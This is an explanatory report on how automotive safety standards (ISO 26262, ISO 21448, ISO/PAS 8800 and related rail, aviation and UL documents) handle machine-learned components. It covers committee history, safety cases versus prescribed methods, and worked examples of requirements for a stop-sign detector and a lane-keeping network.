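This is sensible advice, but it leaves the difficult decisions to the developer. ISO calls for "suitable" pass-fail criteria but doesn't specify what error rate is suitable for a pedestrian detector, how many images a test set needs, or how to show that the set covers the intended conditions.

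The 2022 edition more clearly assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448, in an overview of which standard covers which cause of harm. But none of the standard's 13 numbered clauses is specifically about machine learning. The guidance on it is in section D.2 of an annex on "specific aspects of SOTIF", which also covers communication between cars and infrastructure. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

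ISO's 2019 text doesn't explain why machine learning is in an annex. One likely reason is that an annex let WG 8 publish advice before its members could agree on requirements. The general method also applies to any technology that interprets the surroundings, whether or not it has learned from data, so WG 8 could finish the standard without settling how to develop a neural network. Putting machine learning in an annex made less difference than it might have in ISO 26262, because only the objectives of each clause in the 2019 document were binding, and even the methods in the main text were optional.

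The annex also left the boundary between the two standards unclear. It warns that training can introduce "systematic faults", a term used in ISO 26262, and suggests that developers justify their training tools under that standard's rules for software tools. A missed pedestrian might then fall under ISO 26262 if the cause was a faulty labelling tool, and under SOTIF if the training data included too few examples of people against the sun. Engineers may be unable to tell which of these caused a trained network's error.

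### What the split gained and what it left out

A separate standard let WG 8 publish the second edition of ISO 26262 without first agreeing on how to handle automated driving. It also gave SOTIF a better-suited method, since a stricter ASIL would not help a camera blinded by the sun.

One drawback of a separate standard is that a company can apply ISO 26262 alone. BSI's *Safety as Standard* points out that the accepted level of risk implied by ISO 26262 concerns only malfunctions, not the general use of the vehicle on the road. If SOTIF had become part of ISO 26262, a purchase contract that required the whole series would have included it, but because the two are separate voluntary standards, the customer has to ask for both.

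The larger gap was in software. After 2022, a developer of a pedestrian detector could use ISO 26262 for the conventional program that runs the network and ISO 21448 to analyse what happens when the network is wrong. But neither standard had requirements for specifying, training and testing the network itself comparable to those in ISO 26262 Part 6 for conventional code. ISO first published a document devoted to this, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024, six years after the second edition of ISO 26262.

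The split probably did not cause this gap. WG 8 had only two pages on training in January 2019, so it was not ready to write detailed requirements. Delaying ISO 26262 until it was ready would have held up everything else in the new edition. But once the SOTIF document covered machine learning, there was less pressure to change Part 6.

### Where the revisions stand

WG 8 is now revising both standards. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, work on the second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025. In June 2026, ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* still listed that edition as a newly registered project, with the same scope as the 2022 edition.

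The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along but also at an early stage. The comment period on a second working draft of the vocabulary part closed on 3 March 2026, and that draft was still the latest version at the end of July. Part 7 is also at a second working draft (ISO, *WD 26262-7.2*). A committee draft usually comes next, before the public draft. ISO listed no committee draft of either standard among those it registered in May (ISO, 2026) or July (ISO, 2026).

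The first edition of ISO 21448 took about 17 months to get from public draft to publication. If the third edition of ISO 26262 takes as long, it will not appear before 2028, slightly later than UL Solutions' earliest date of 2027. In May 2026, ISO's committee for earth-moving machinery also registered a draft of its own separate SOTIF standard.

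## Should a standard prescribe methods or ask for a safety case?

A standards committee can list the methods that developers must use, or state what they must show and let them choose the methods. ISO 26262 combines graded tables of methods with a requirement for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Many of the listed methods did not work on machine-learned components, and nobody could yet say what should replace them. Committees in other fields faced the same problem and responded by discouraging machine learning, sorting its uses by difficulty, asking developers for a safety argument, or setting objectives for the learning process.

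### Discouraging artificial intelligence

Engineers have often read IEC 61508, the parent of ISO 26262, as advising against artificial intelligence in all but the least critical systems. The standard grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing about railways, report that AI is "positively not recommended" above SIL 1. The chip maker Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* interprets the 2010 edition the same way, and Radlak and colleagues took a similar view.

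The actual wording is narrower. Part 3 (IEC, 1997) listed techniques for designing software architecture, many of them ways to tolerate faults. One row, "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", has no recommendation at SIL 1 and is marked "NR", for "not recommended", at SIL 2 to 4.

Part 7 of IEC (2000) describes this technique as an AI system that forecasts faults from trends, corrects them, and supports maintenance and supervision, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. The references are a 1986 conference paper and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by people, unlike a neural network that detects pedestrians. Analog Devices quotes almost the same description from the 2010 edition, so the entry had changed little.

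A developer may still use a technique marked NR after explaining the reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor.

The broad reading still makes some sense, because a committee that distrusted a rule-based system for correcting faults would hardly have trusted a neural network to control the brakes. The literal reading would not help a developer much, because the network would still have to meet the rest of Part 3, which begins with a specification of the software's safety requirements.

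Europe's railway committee wrote the broader rule into EN 50716, its 2023 standard for railway software. The standard's architecture table has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which makes no recommendation for or against AI at "Basic Integrity", the grade below SIL 1. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of a draft amendment from April 2026, in which the committee says it kept its restrictive provisions for more critical software because there were too few mature standards for verifying machine learning to justify relaxing them.

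The amendment therefore adds guidance but no new technical requirements. It clarifies that the table covers software that performs functions on the railway, and does not directly apply to tools such as a program that drafts test cases. The committee also lists four problems that it is not confident existing techniques, or those under development, can solve. Three also arise in cars: incomplete training data, trained software that engineers cannot analyse, and the difficulty of showing that the software has learned the right function. The fourth covers deliberately misleading inputs and models that learn correlations instead of causes.

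### What auditors gain from a list

Compliance with a list of methods is easy to check. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen's chapter for engineering students, describes how this works in the process industry. Manufacturers write manuals that set out the methods their engineers must follow, and an outside assessor certifies that the manuals meet the standard. The manual for one ABB industrial controller allows programmers to use function block diagrams up to SIL 3, but sequential function charts only up to SIL 2. An auditor can check in minutes whether a project followed that rule.

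Independent assessment of a whole safety system is also manageable. According to Lundteigen, one or two people typically need a few days to prepare and one or two days for the visit and interviews. They check a sample of documents against a list of questions, such as whether the program shuts the system down if nobody repairs a fault in time. Two assessors with the same list are likely to reach similar conclusions, and a supplier can estimate the cost before starting work. Competitors must meet the same rules, so a company gains nothing by writing a more persuasive report.

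Even so, the IEC warned in its 1997 text that choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required level of safety, and that no formula can give the right combination for every application. Assessors rely on experience that the listed methods tend to produce safe software, but there was no comparable record for learned components. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues concluded in their November 2024 survey, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, that the methods then in use could not address the challenges inherent in AI systems.

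Lists can also outlast the technology they were written for. In 2019, engineers were applying an entry about 1980s expert systems to neural networks. Ullrich and colleagues wanted standards to leave room for future techniques.

### Sorting the uses

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a 73-page Technical Report known as TR 5469, offers a finer distinction than a single warning. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to how well engineers can assure it:

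- In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. A small decision tree that uses three sensor readings to detect an overheating battery could qualify, because a reviewer can follow every branch.
- In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods for demonstrating them. A pedestrian detector for daytime use on a known set of streets might belong here.
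- In Class III, engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of properties and methods. One candidate is a network that turns camera images into steering commands and continues to learn on the road.

A component's class depends on what engineers can show about it, so two neural networks may belong in different classes.

The report separately grades how the AI is used. The examples in this table apply its levels to a car:

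| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for signs of wear in the brake sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, with automated decisions about the function possible | A tool that generates brake-control software |
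| B2 | Used only in development, without such decisions | A tool that suggests tests for engineers to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A speed planner that makes the emergency brake intervene more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A voice assistant with no connection to the brakes |

This lets developers choose to depend less on the AI instead of improving it. For example, a learned speed planner belongs in level C instead of A1 if a conventionally programmed monitor, like the obstacle detector that Salay and Czarnecki proposed, can prevent every collision the planner might cause.

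In 1997 the IEC had already recommended a similar arrangement, called a "safety bag", for SIL 2 to 4. A monitor on an independent computer stops the main computer from doing anything unsafe, even if the monitor cannot check whether the main computer is doing its job correctly. This works only if conventional software can recognise the danger, which is hard when the danger depends on whether someone on the pavement is about to cross in front of the car.

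Sorting also leaves the hardest judgement to the developer, who must decide whether adequate methods exist. That question separates Class II from Class III, and the committees had been unable to agree on it. A company that wants to sell a pedestrian detector has a commercial incentive to choose Class II.

As a Technical Report, TR 5469 cannot contain requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards issued an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in June of that year. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the Technical Specification TS 22440, with three planned parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The parts were still drafts in 2025.

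### Asking for an argument

The American standards organisation UL went furthest towards letting developers choose their own methods. It published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars, in April 2020 and issued further editions in 2022 and 2023. UL 4600 requires developers to write a safety case and gives them long lists of prompts about what to consider. It does not specify how to train a network or what error rate the network may have.

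The prompts include unusual road users, gaps in the training data, sensors that degrade, and owners who skip maintenance. Every safety case must address some of them, but developers may skip others if they give a reason. A developer who had tested a camera only in good light would therefore face questions about the camera's limits before release. Independent assessors then check whether the safety case is thorough and supported by the evidence. In the preface to its 2019 draft, UL warned that conforming to the standard does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

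UL 4600 thus also contains a checklist, but it lists questions instead of methods. An auditor can easily check whether the developer answered each question, but needs more time and expertise to judge whether the answers are good.

UL left open how to build the argument for a learned component. Researchers at the University of York published a method for this in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, which a team could apply to a network that detects pedestrians at crossings:

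1. **Scope.** The team starts with the safety requirement that the wider hazard analysis has given the network, such as detecting anyone on a crossing early enough for the car to stop. It also describes the car around the network and the conditions in which it will drive.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into requirements the network can be tested against. They might set the largest acceptable share of pedestrians missed at 50 metres, and state that the limit also applies in rain and low sun.
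3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain, collects separate sets for training, internal testing and final verification, and explains any gaps.
4. **Training.** Developers choose a type of model, train it, and record the reasons for their choices. They use the internal test data to decide whether to continue.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the finished network on data the developers did not use, and checks it against each requirement from stage 2.
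6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the car and test the two together. They also plan how the car will detect and handle the network's errors, and conditions that differ from the team's assumptions.

At each stage the team fills in a template for one part of the argument, and the parts together form the network's safety case. If the network has too many misses in low sun during verification, the team returns to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images or restrict when the system may operate.

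AMLAS sets the order of the work, but the team still has to justify its own error limit in stage 2. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, written by researchers at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, identifies other limitations. Evidence about data quality and robustness takes a lot of resources to produce, most of the work is manual, and AMLAS does not fully address systems that keep learning in use.

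A safety case is attractive mainly because developers can write one for technology that has no established tests. The IET, a professional body for engineers, says in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that UK developers would normally show that a system is safe by following recognised standards, but may argue from first principles if none exist. It concludes that AI developers need "alternative safety arguments" because their methods differ so much from those the conventional standards recommend.

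A safety case can combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. The developer of a pedestrian detector might show that the network performs well in ordinary daylight, that a separate check recognises glare, and that the car slows down whenever glare is detected. None of these would be enough alone, and a prescriptive standard written before anyone had studied glare would probably have required none of them.

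### Looking for evidence against the claim

The main objection to safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A well-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. Those responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

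A list gives some protection against this because developers must run a required test even if they expect a bad result. But people can complete a checklist without much thought. The failure in the Nimrod case was partly a lack of curiosity, and neither form of standard can make people curious.

Defenders of safety cases rely partly on independent assessors, who have less reason than developers do to want a favourable answer. But assessors still start from an argument the developer has framed, and they need to understand the technology well enough to notice what is missing, which may be difficult. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a paper by France's rail safety agency, EPSF, on authorising machine learning, states that the agency had no expertise in the field.

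Another reply is to make the search for counter-arguments part of the method. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby do this in their Assurance 2.0 approach, where they call the counter-arguments "defeaters". If a developer claims that a network reliably detects pedestrians in daylight, a defeater might be that almost all the test images were taken with the sun behind the camera. The developer must refute it, perhaps with new tests in low sun, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would change the conclusion.

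An argument that includes defeaters is better than one with only supporting evidence, but developers may still choose defeaters they know how to answer. The Warwick and Wayve researchers, who favour Assurance 2.0, acknowledge that confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters remain problems. UL 4600's prompts can help because people outside the project wrote them. A good safety case may therefore need a list of questions like these, even if nobody can reliably prescribe methods.

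### Setting objectives in aviation

Aviation's joint committee on artificial intelligence chose a position between prescribing methods and asking for a safety case. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, formed the committee in June 2019. It is known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, and it is writing a single standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

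The committee began by studying why the existing standards did not fit. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) sets out the reasons it found, which resemble those Salay and Czarnecki gave for cars.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with US regulators, describes how the draft sets objectives for the development process. The number and rigour of these objectives depend on how serious a failure would be. An objective might be to show that the training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Developers could choose how to show this but could not omit it, and an assessor would have a fixed set of objectives to check.

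The draft applies these objectives to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat this as a single unit, and existing standards still cover the rest of the aircraft. The committee describes safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. This is closer to the tolerable error rates that Spanfelner and colleagues wanted for cars than to ISO 26262's treatment of software.

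The committee made this manageable by excluding the hardest cases. The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it above Development Assurance Level C, on a scale where A is the strictest.

What that ceiling excludes depends on the aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A on a large passenger aircraft, but may need only level C on many small ones. The draft could therefore cover a learned function on a light aircraft but exclude the same function on an airliner, even though its failure could destroy either aircraft.

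EUROCAE reports that drone makers and start-ups find the objectives in the current aviation software standard abstract and hard to turn into engineering tasks. Established manufacturers have staff who know what certification authorities expect. A small company without such staff may prefer to be told which tests to run.

Agreement has been slow. The committee planned to publish its first report within six months, but SAE issued it in April 2021, almost two years after the work began. A first SAE ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own public consultation that August, as it announced in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The target date for publication has moved several times:

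| When the target was current | Planned publication |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| June 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The first date comes from an earlier version of EUROCAE's page for the committee. The latest comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026. Supporting documents are due in June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Even if the standard meets its latest date, it will have taken seven and a half years, well past the point at which ISO would cancel a project under its new rules.

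UL published the first edition of UL 4600 less than a year after the aviation committee began work. A standard that leaves methods to the developer gives its committee less to agree on, but the two groups also had different aims. UL 4600 is a voluntary standard that a company can adopt without a regulator's approval. The aviation committee wants certification authorities to accept its standard as a way of meeting their rules when they approve aircraft. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has already cited the draft in a proposal on AI assurance, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation.

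## What does ISO/PAS 8800 require, and what does it leave open?

ISO/PAS 8800 covers a learned component from its first safety requirements to monitoring on the road. At each stage, developers must define what they are doing, justify it and keep records. The document does not set the performance level a component must reach, so each developer must find that number elsewhere.

### From proposal to publication

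Work on ISO/PAS 8800 began on 10 September 2021, according to DIN. Two weeks later, ISO (2021) submitted a presentation on the project to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. ISO proposed a document that would be compatible with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and would close the gaps in ISO 26262 on AI components. ISO planned a PAS from the start, rather than settling for this weaker type of document after failing to agree on a full standard.

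WG 14 wrote the text. Its convenor, Simon Burton, a computer scientist at the University of York, led the document's development, according to AcademicJobs' profile *Simon Burton*. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts from industry and universities in 17 countries took part.

In *AI and Functional Safety* (March 2023), Simkin forecast when ISO/PAS 8800 and two related documents would appear. The related documents were TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by how well engineers can assure them, and TS 5083, which covers the design and testing of level 3 and 4 automated driving systems.

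| Document | Stage in March 2023 | Forecast | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Final publication stage | Spring 2023 | Published in the first half of 2024 | At least six months |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Internal draft | March 2024 | Published on 13 December 2024 | Almost nine months |
| TS 5083 | Draft | End of 2023 | Still a draft in December 2024 | More than eleven months |

All three documents were late, even TR 5469, which had seemed finished. They also depended on each other, which may have added to the delays. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on TR 5469 and cites its clauses by number, and TS 5083 has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

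The committee's text of ISO/PAS 8800 is dated 6 August 2024. According to ISO, national bodies voted on the draft from 21 August to 16 October. ISO published the document 39 months after the project started. The final edition has the same 15 clauses as the August text, with one small change in how it describes its relation to ISO 26262. In August, ISO described adapting three parts of that series, on system development, software and supporting processes, while the final introduction refers to the whole series.

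### Deciding when it applies

Developers first ask whether any safety requirement falls on the AI. This can happen because the AI performs the function itself or because it acts as a safety mechanism for something else. If the AI does have such a requirement, developers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside one or both of the older standards:

| System | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
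| Conventional stability control | Yes | No | No |
| Engine controller that uses AI to improve performance | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that estimates the charge left in a battery | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that detects road signs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ISO gives an engine controller as an example of AI that ISO 21448 does not cover, because the controller does not have to interpret the car's surroundings.

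The battery estimator comes from *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a case study by the Swedish research institute RISE. If the estimator reports too little charge, the charger may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the cabin. The study proposes a "safety cage", a conventional program that monitors the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks dangerous estimates. Engineers develop the cage under ISO 26262 and the neural network under ISO/PAS 8800. The network must still meet a safety requirement for any dangerous errors the cage cannot catch.

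ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, so developers have to take the hazards and the resulting safety requirements from their work under the other standards.

### Requirements for a stop-sign detector

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies one round of the process to a camera-based road-sign detector. Hawkins works at York and belongs to the British committee that mirrors SC 32, so the example comes from someone close to the drafting and is not an outside test of the document.

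In the example, software first cleans up each camera image and may reject it if it is too dark or noisy. A neural network then draws a box around each object it finds and labels the type of sign. Other software tracks the signs over many frames and decides what the car should do.

The developers begin by describing the detector's possible inputs, meaning both the driving conditions and technical details such as image resolution. The vehicle-level analysis then gives the detector three requirements for stop signs:

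- It must detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers make sense only in the context of the whole car. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds. With a camera taking 30 frames a second, the detector would get about 170 frames of the sign and could miss it in eight of them. But a false report in 1% of frames would mean one about every three seconds, so the car must not brake in response to just one detection. Hawkins suggests that the system could also check a reported sign against the car's GPS location.

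The 95% figure also allows a dangerous pattern of errors. If the team calculates it over all signs together, a detector could pass while missing one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears, perhaps because those signs are damaged. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify that their detailed requirements are enough to meet the vehicle-level ones, and a reviewer could use that rule to ask for a separate limit on signs that the detector never detects.

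The team next turns the three requirements into something a machine learning developer can measure. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. Fit is the area a box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The network must score at least 0.90, and the team must show that this threshold satisfies all three requirements.

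The network must also reach 0.90 across a range of conditions. The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, though some could not occur.

Developers must link every AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. If the detector meets a requirement only in some conditions, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the car. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, weaknesses that appear after release are another recommended source of requirements.

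### Choosing a design and preparing the data

Developers must explain why their chosen type of AI can meet the requirements. They must also add "sufficient measures" to reduce the risk from its errors and argue that these measures work together. An annex gives examples for developers to choose from, such as redundancy, better estimates of a neural network's confidence and ways to deal with inputs unlike the training data.

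Hawkins's example starts from a network that had already worked in an automated truck, which reduces the training needed. The team trains many versions and discards those that fail the requirements. It then picks the remaining version with the best balance between missed signs and false detections, and records its reasons.

ISO/PAS 8800 has about 15 pages on data, compared with less than two pages on machine learning as a whole in the 2019 SOTIF document. Developers must look for gaps or errors in each data set that could make the AI violate its safety requirements. They must then set data requirements to prevent or reduce those problems. Hawkins's data set contains about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, and it falls short in several ways:

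| Requirement for the data | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Images must resemble those from the car's camera | A different camera took them | Check that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| Signs must be ones used on UK roads | The images come from Germany | Remove signs that Britain does not use |
| Boxes must contain the whole sign, including hidden parts | People draw the boxes and make mistakes | Train the staff and check random samples |
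| Each type of sign must appear equally often | There are few wildlife warnings and many speed limits | Merge the wildlife signs into one class and use fewer speed-limit images |
| Images must cover every viable combination of conditions | Too few show heavy rain | Add artificial images |

Some of these responses are stronger than others. Removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Meeting the last requirement with even one image of each type of sign in each of the 1,728 combinations would take 74,304 images, more than the whole data set contains.

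The team fills such gaps with artificial images, using equations to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain. The evidence for the detector then depends partly on a second AI system, which could generate rain that looks right to people but differs from what a wet camera records. Hawkins has staff check random samples. ISO/PAS 8800 has general rules on confidence in development tools, but ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI.

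### Testing and safety analysis

Developers must test each AI component on its own where they can, then test the integrated AI system, and then confirm that it meets its safety requirements in the vehicle. Every component test needs a pass-fail criterion. Some methods for choosing tests, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, come from Part 6 of ISO 26262. Developers must also look for evidence that the system has no unintended functions, which is difficult when nobody can interpret how the network works.

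In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the network prepare the final test images, including extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team then adds increasing amounts of artificial haze, and the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

That setting describes the edited images, so the team still needs to know how thick a real fog it represents. Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good as a competent driver at spotting signs in fog. The team cannot show this from the haze score without also measuring how well drivers do in the same conditions. If real fog can be thicker than the network can handle, the team can improve the network or ask the vehicle engineers to restrict where the car may drive.

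In safety analysis, as the RISE researchers describe it, developers estimate how dangerous a failed test is, find the cause and reduce the risk. A missed sign in fog might result from too few foggy images, a poorly designed network or a requirement that left out fog, and each calls for a different correction. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model to support this work. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) had earlier proposed basing safety arguments on the links between a learned component's failures and their causes.

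The RISE experiments on the battery estimator show why the choice of tests matters. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, the researchers fixed one binary digit in the voltage, current or temperature data at 0 or 1, then compared the network's estimates with those from clean data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors. Fixing a digit at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but those temperature faults affected the estimates least, so engineers could not have predicted the effect on the estimates from the distortion in the data alone.

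One voltage fault, which fixed a digit at 1, had no effect until the battery fell below about 44% charge, because the digit was already 1 at higher charge levels. A test on a nearly full battery would have missed the fault. The researchers measured how far the estimates moved and left testing the safety cage to future work. The study therefore demonstrates a useful test but does not show that the complete estimator is safe.

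### Building the argument and keeping it current

The results go into an assurance argument, ISO/PAS 8800's term for a safety case. For the stop-sign detector, the main claim is that the network meets the safety requirements assigned to it in the vehicle analysis. Supporting claims cover the detailed requirements, the data, the choice of network and the final tests, each with its own evidence. Hawkins builds the argument in five parts as the work proceeds.

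An annex gives an example argument structure for supervised learning. It also marks where developers should explain why a reader should trust an assumption, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. In Hawkins's example, the use of generated rain would need such an explanation. ISO/PAS 8800 also has developers evaluate the finished argument.

The argument can become outdated once cars are on the road. A city might install signs with a new reflective coating that confuses the camera, even though the network has not changed. Developers therefore plan how to collect data from the road, assess new risks and respond to them, and they re-evaluate the argument periodically. If they retrain the network, they have to validate and approve it again before sending it to cars. This makes frequent updates possible but doesn't solve the problem of carrying evidence over from an older network. Hawkins's example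 stops before this stage.

### What the committee left to developers

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the processes or product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. It says this is because AI has too many applications in cars and the technology changes too fast. The document instead focuses on principles for building an argument for each project.

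ISO/PAS 8800 has binding requirements for anyone who claims to conform to it. A company does not conform if it keeps no record of how it collected its data, or gives no reason for its choice of network. But words such as "sufficient" and "adequately" leave the difficult judgements to the developer and whoever reviews the work. Two companies could both conform and choose very different error limits for the same kind of detector.

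Because of this approach, ISO/PAS 8800 sets no numerical targets. ISO 26262 gives a target failure rate for hardware at each of the higher ASILs, but ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent for a network's errors. An annex lists typical performance measures but does not require any particular score. A single score would have been hard to justify, because a missed stop sign and a wrong battery estimate have different consequences, and vehicles differ in which errors their other systems can correct.

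ISO also says that ISO/PAS 8800 focuses mainly on machine learning, but not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind most camera systems. A short annex does explain how to identify software units within systems that use neural networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* calls the document the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concludes that it and the related standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of deep neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) says the document has only a few short sections on value alignment, or whether an AI system pursues what people intend.

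These gaps may reflect compromises between committee members or, just as plausibly, what engineers did not yet know. ISO's early choice of a PAS suggests that it expected the subject to keep changing.

Some engineers see the general approach as an advantage. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, point out that little of the content is specific to cars. They recommend that other industries, including rail and nuclear power, use it until they have their own standards.

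### Who works out the component's targets?

The absence of targets matters less if the vehicle analysis supplies them. Hawkins's example starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but it doesn't give that number or show how to calculate 95% of frames from it. A developer following the example would have to work out both.

Engineers at BMW and the safety firm Exida, among others, wrote *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the 2025 paper that criticised ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming this work was already done. They had developed the safety framework for BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away.

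The engineers accept that the older standards work reasonably well when a driver is watching. In a lane-keeping system, for example, a simple program can limit how sharply the car steers. The driver can correct any steering mistake within that limit, so the developer might allow one such mistake per 1,000 hours and check this on the road. At level 3 the driver may be unable to react in time, so the sensors and software have to meet much stricter limits. The engineers argue that ISO 21448 is vague about how to derive these.

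Their alternative is to calculate the risk of the whole system from measurements of its parts. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. A Bayesian estimate that allows for the limited data gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is:

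p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. The reduction in testing depends on independence, as it does with the redundant detectors that Salay and Czarnecki proposed.

Burton and other York researchers published a worked example of such a breakdown in October 2025, though not as a reply to the BMW paper. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane, using a neural network to detect the lane markings. The researchers start with a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for leaving the safe area, which is also ISO 26262's ASIL D target for random hardware failures.

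Part of this allowance goes to the software that estimates the car's position. Its error may exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row only 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The researchers then ask how often the network may be wrong in a single frame. They assume that errors tend to follow one another, with a growth factor of 1.05 per frame, and want the probability of 143 consecutive errors to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The following equation reproduces their result, where p is the probability of an error in the first frame:

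p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

This gives p ≈ 0.027, so the network would have to be right in 97.3% of frames. The equation is only a rough model, because its later terms exceed 1 and cannot be probabilities. These oversized terms exaggerate the risk and make the limit stricter than necessary.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then lower the required accuracy to 88.9%, citing other protections in the system and the results of offline validation. This allows about four times as many errors, and they do not show how the lower figure follows from the original target. They also require the network to find more than 91% of lane markings and more than 99.5% of its detections to be correct, and they use the stricter error limit for those two figures.

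The example shows that engineers can trace a network's targets back to a limit for the whole car. But it covers one function at a constant speed with no overtaking, and the researchers leave the full derivations to later work. They describe it as the first detailed case study of its kind. If so, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 before anyone had publicly demonstrated in detail the step that it assumes developers have completed. That supports the BMW engineers' criticism, at least as a description of the guidance available in 2024.

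### The successor

ISO has already begun to replace ISO/PAS 8800, marking it for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication. The committee initially considered splitting it into two new PAS. It dropped the proposal for the second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March, and also abandoned the first.

By then it had a more ambitious plan. On 3 March ISO received a proposal for a full International Standard on definitions and concepts, and on 7 October it registered two International Standard projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will set out the vocabulary and concepts. *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any type of AI, and later parts will add more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning.

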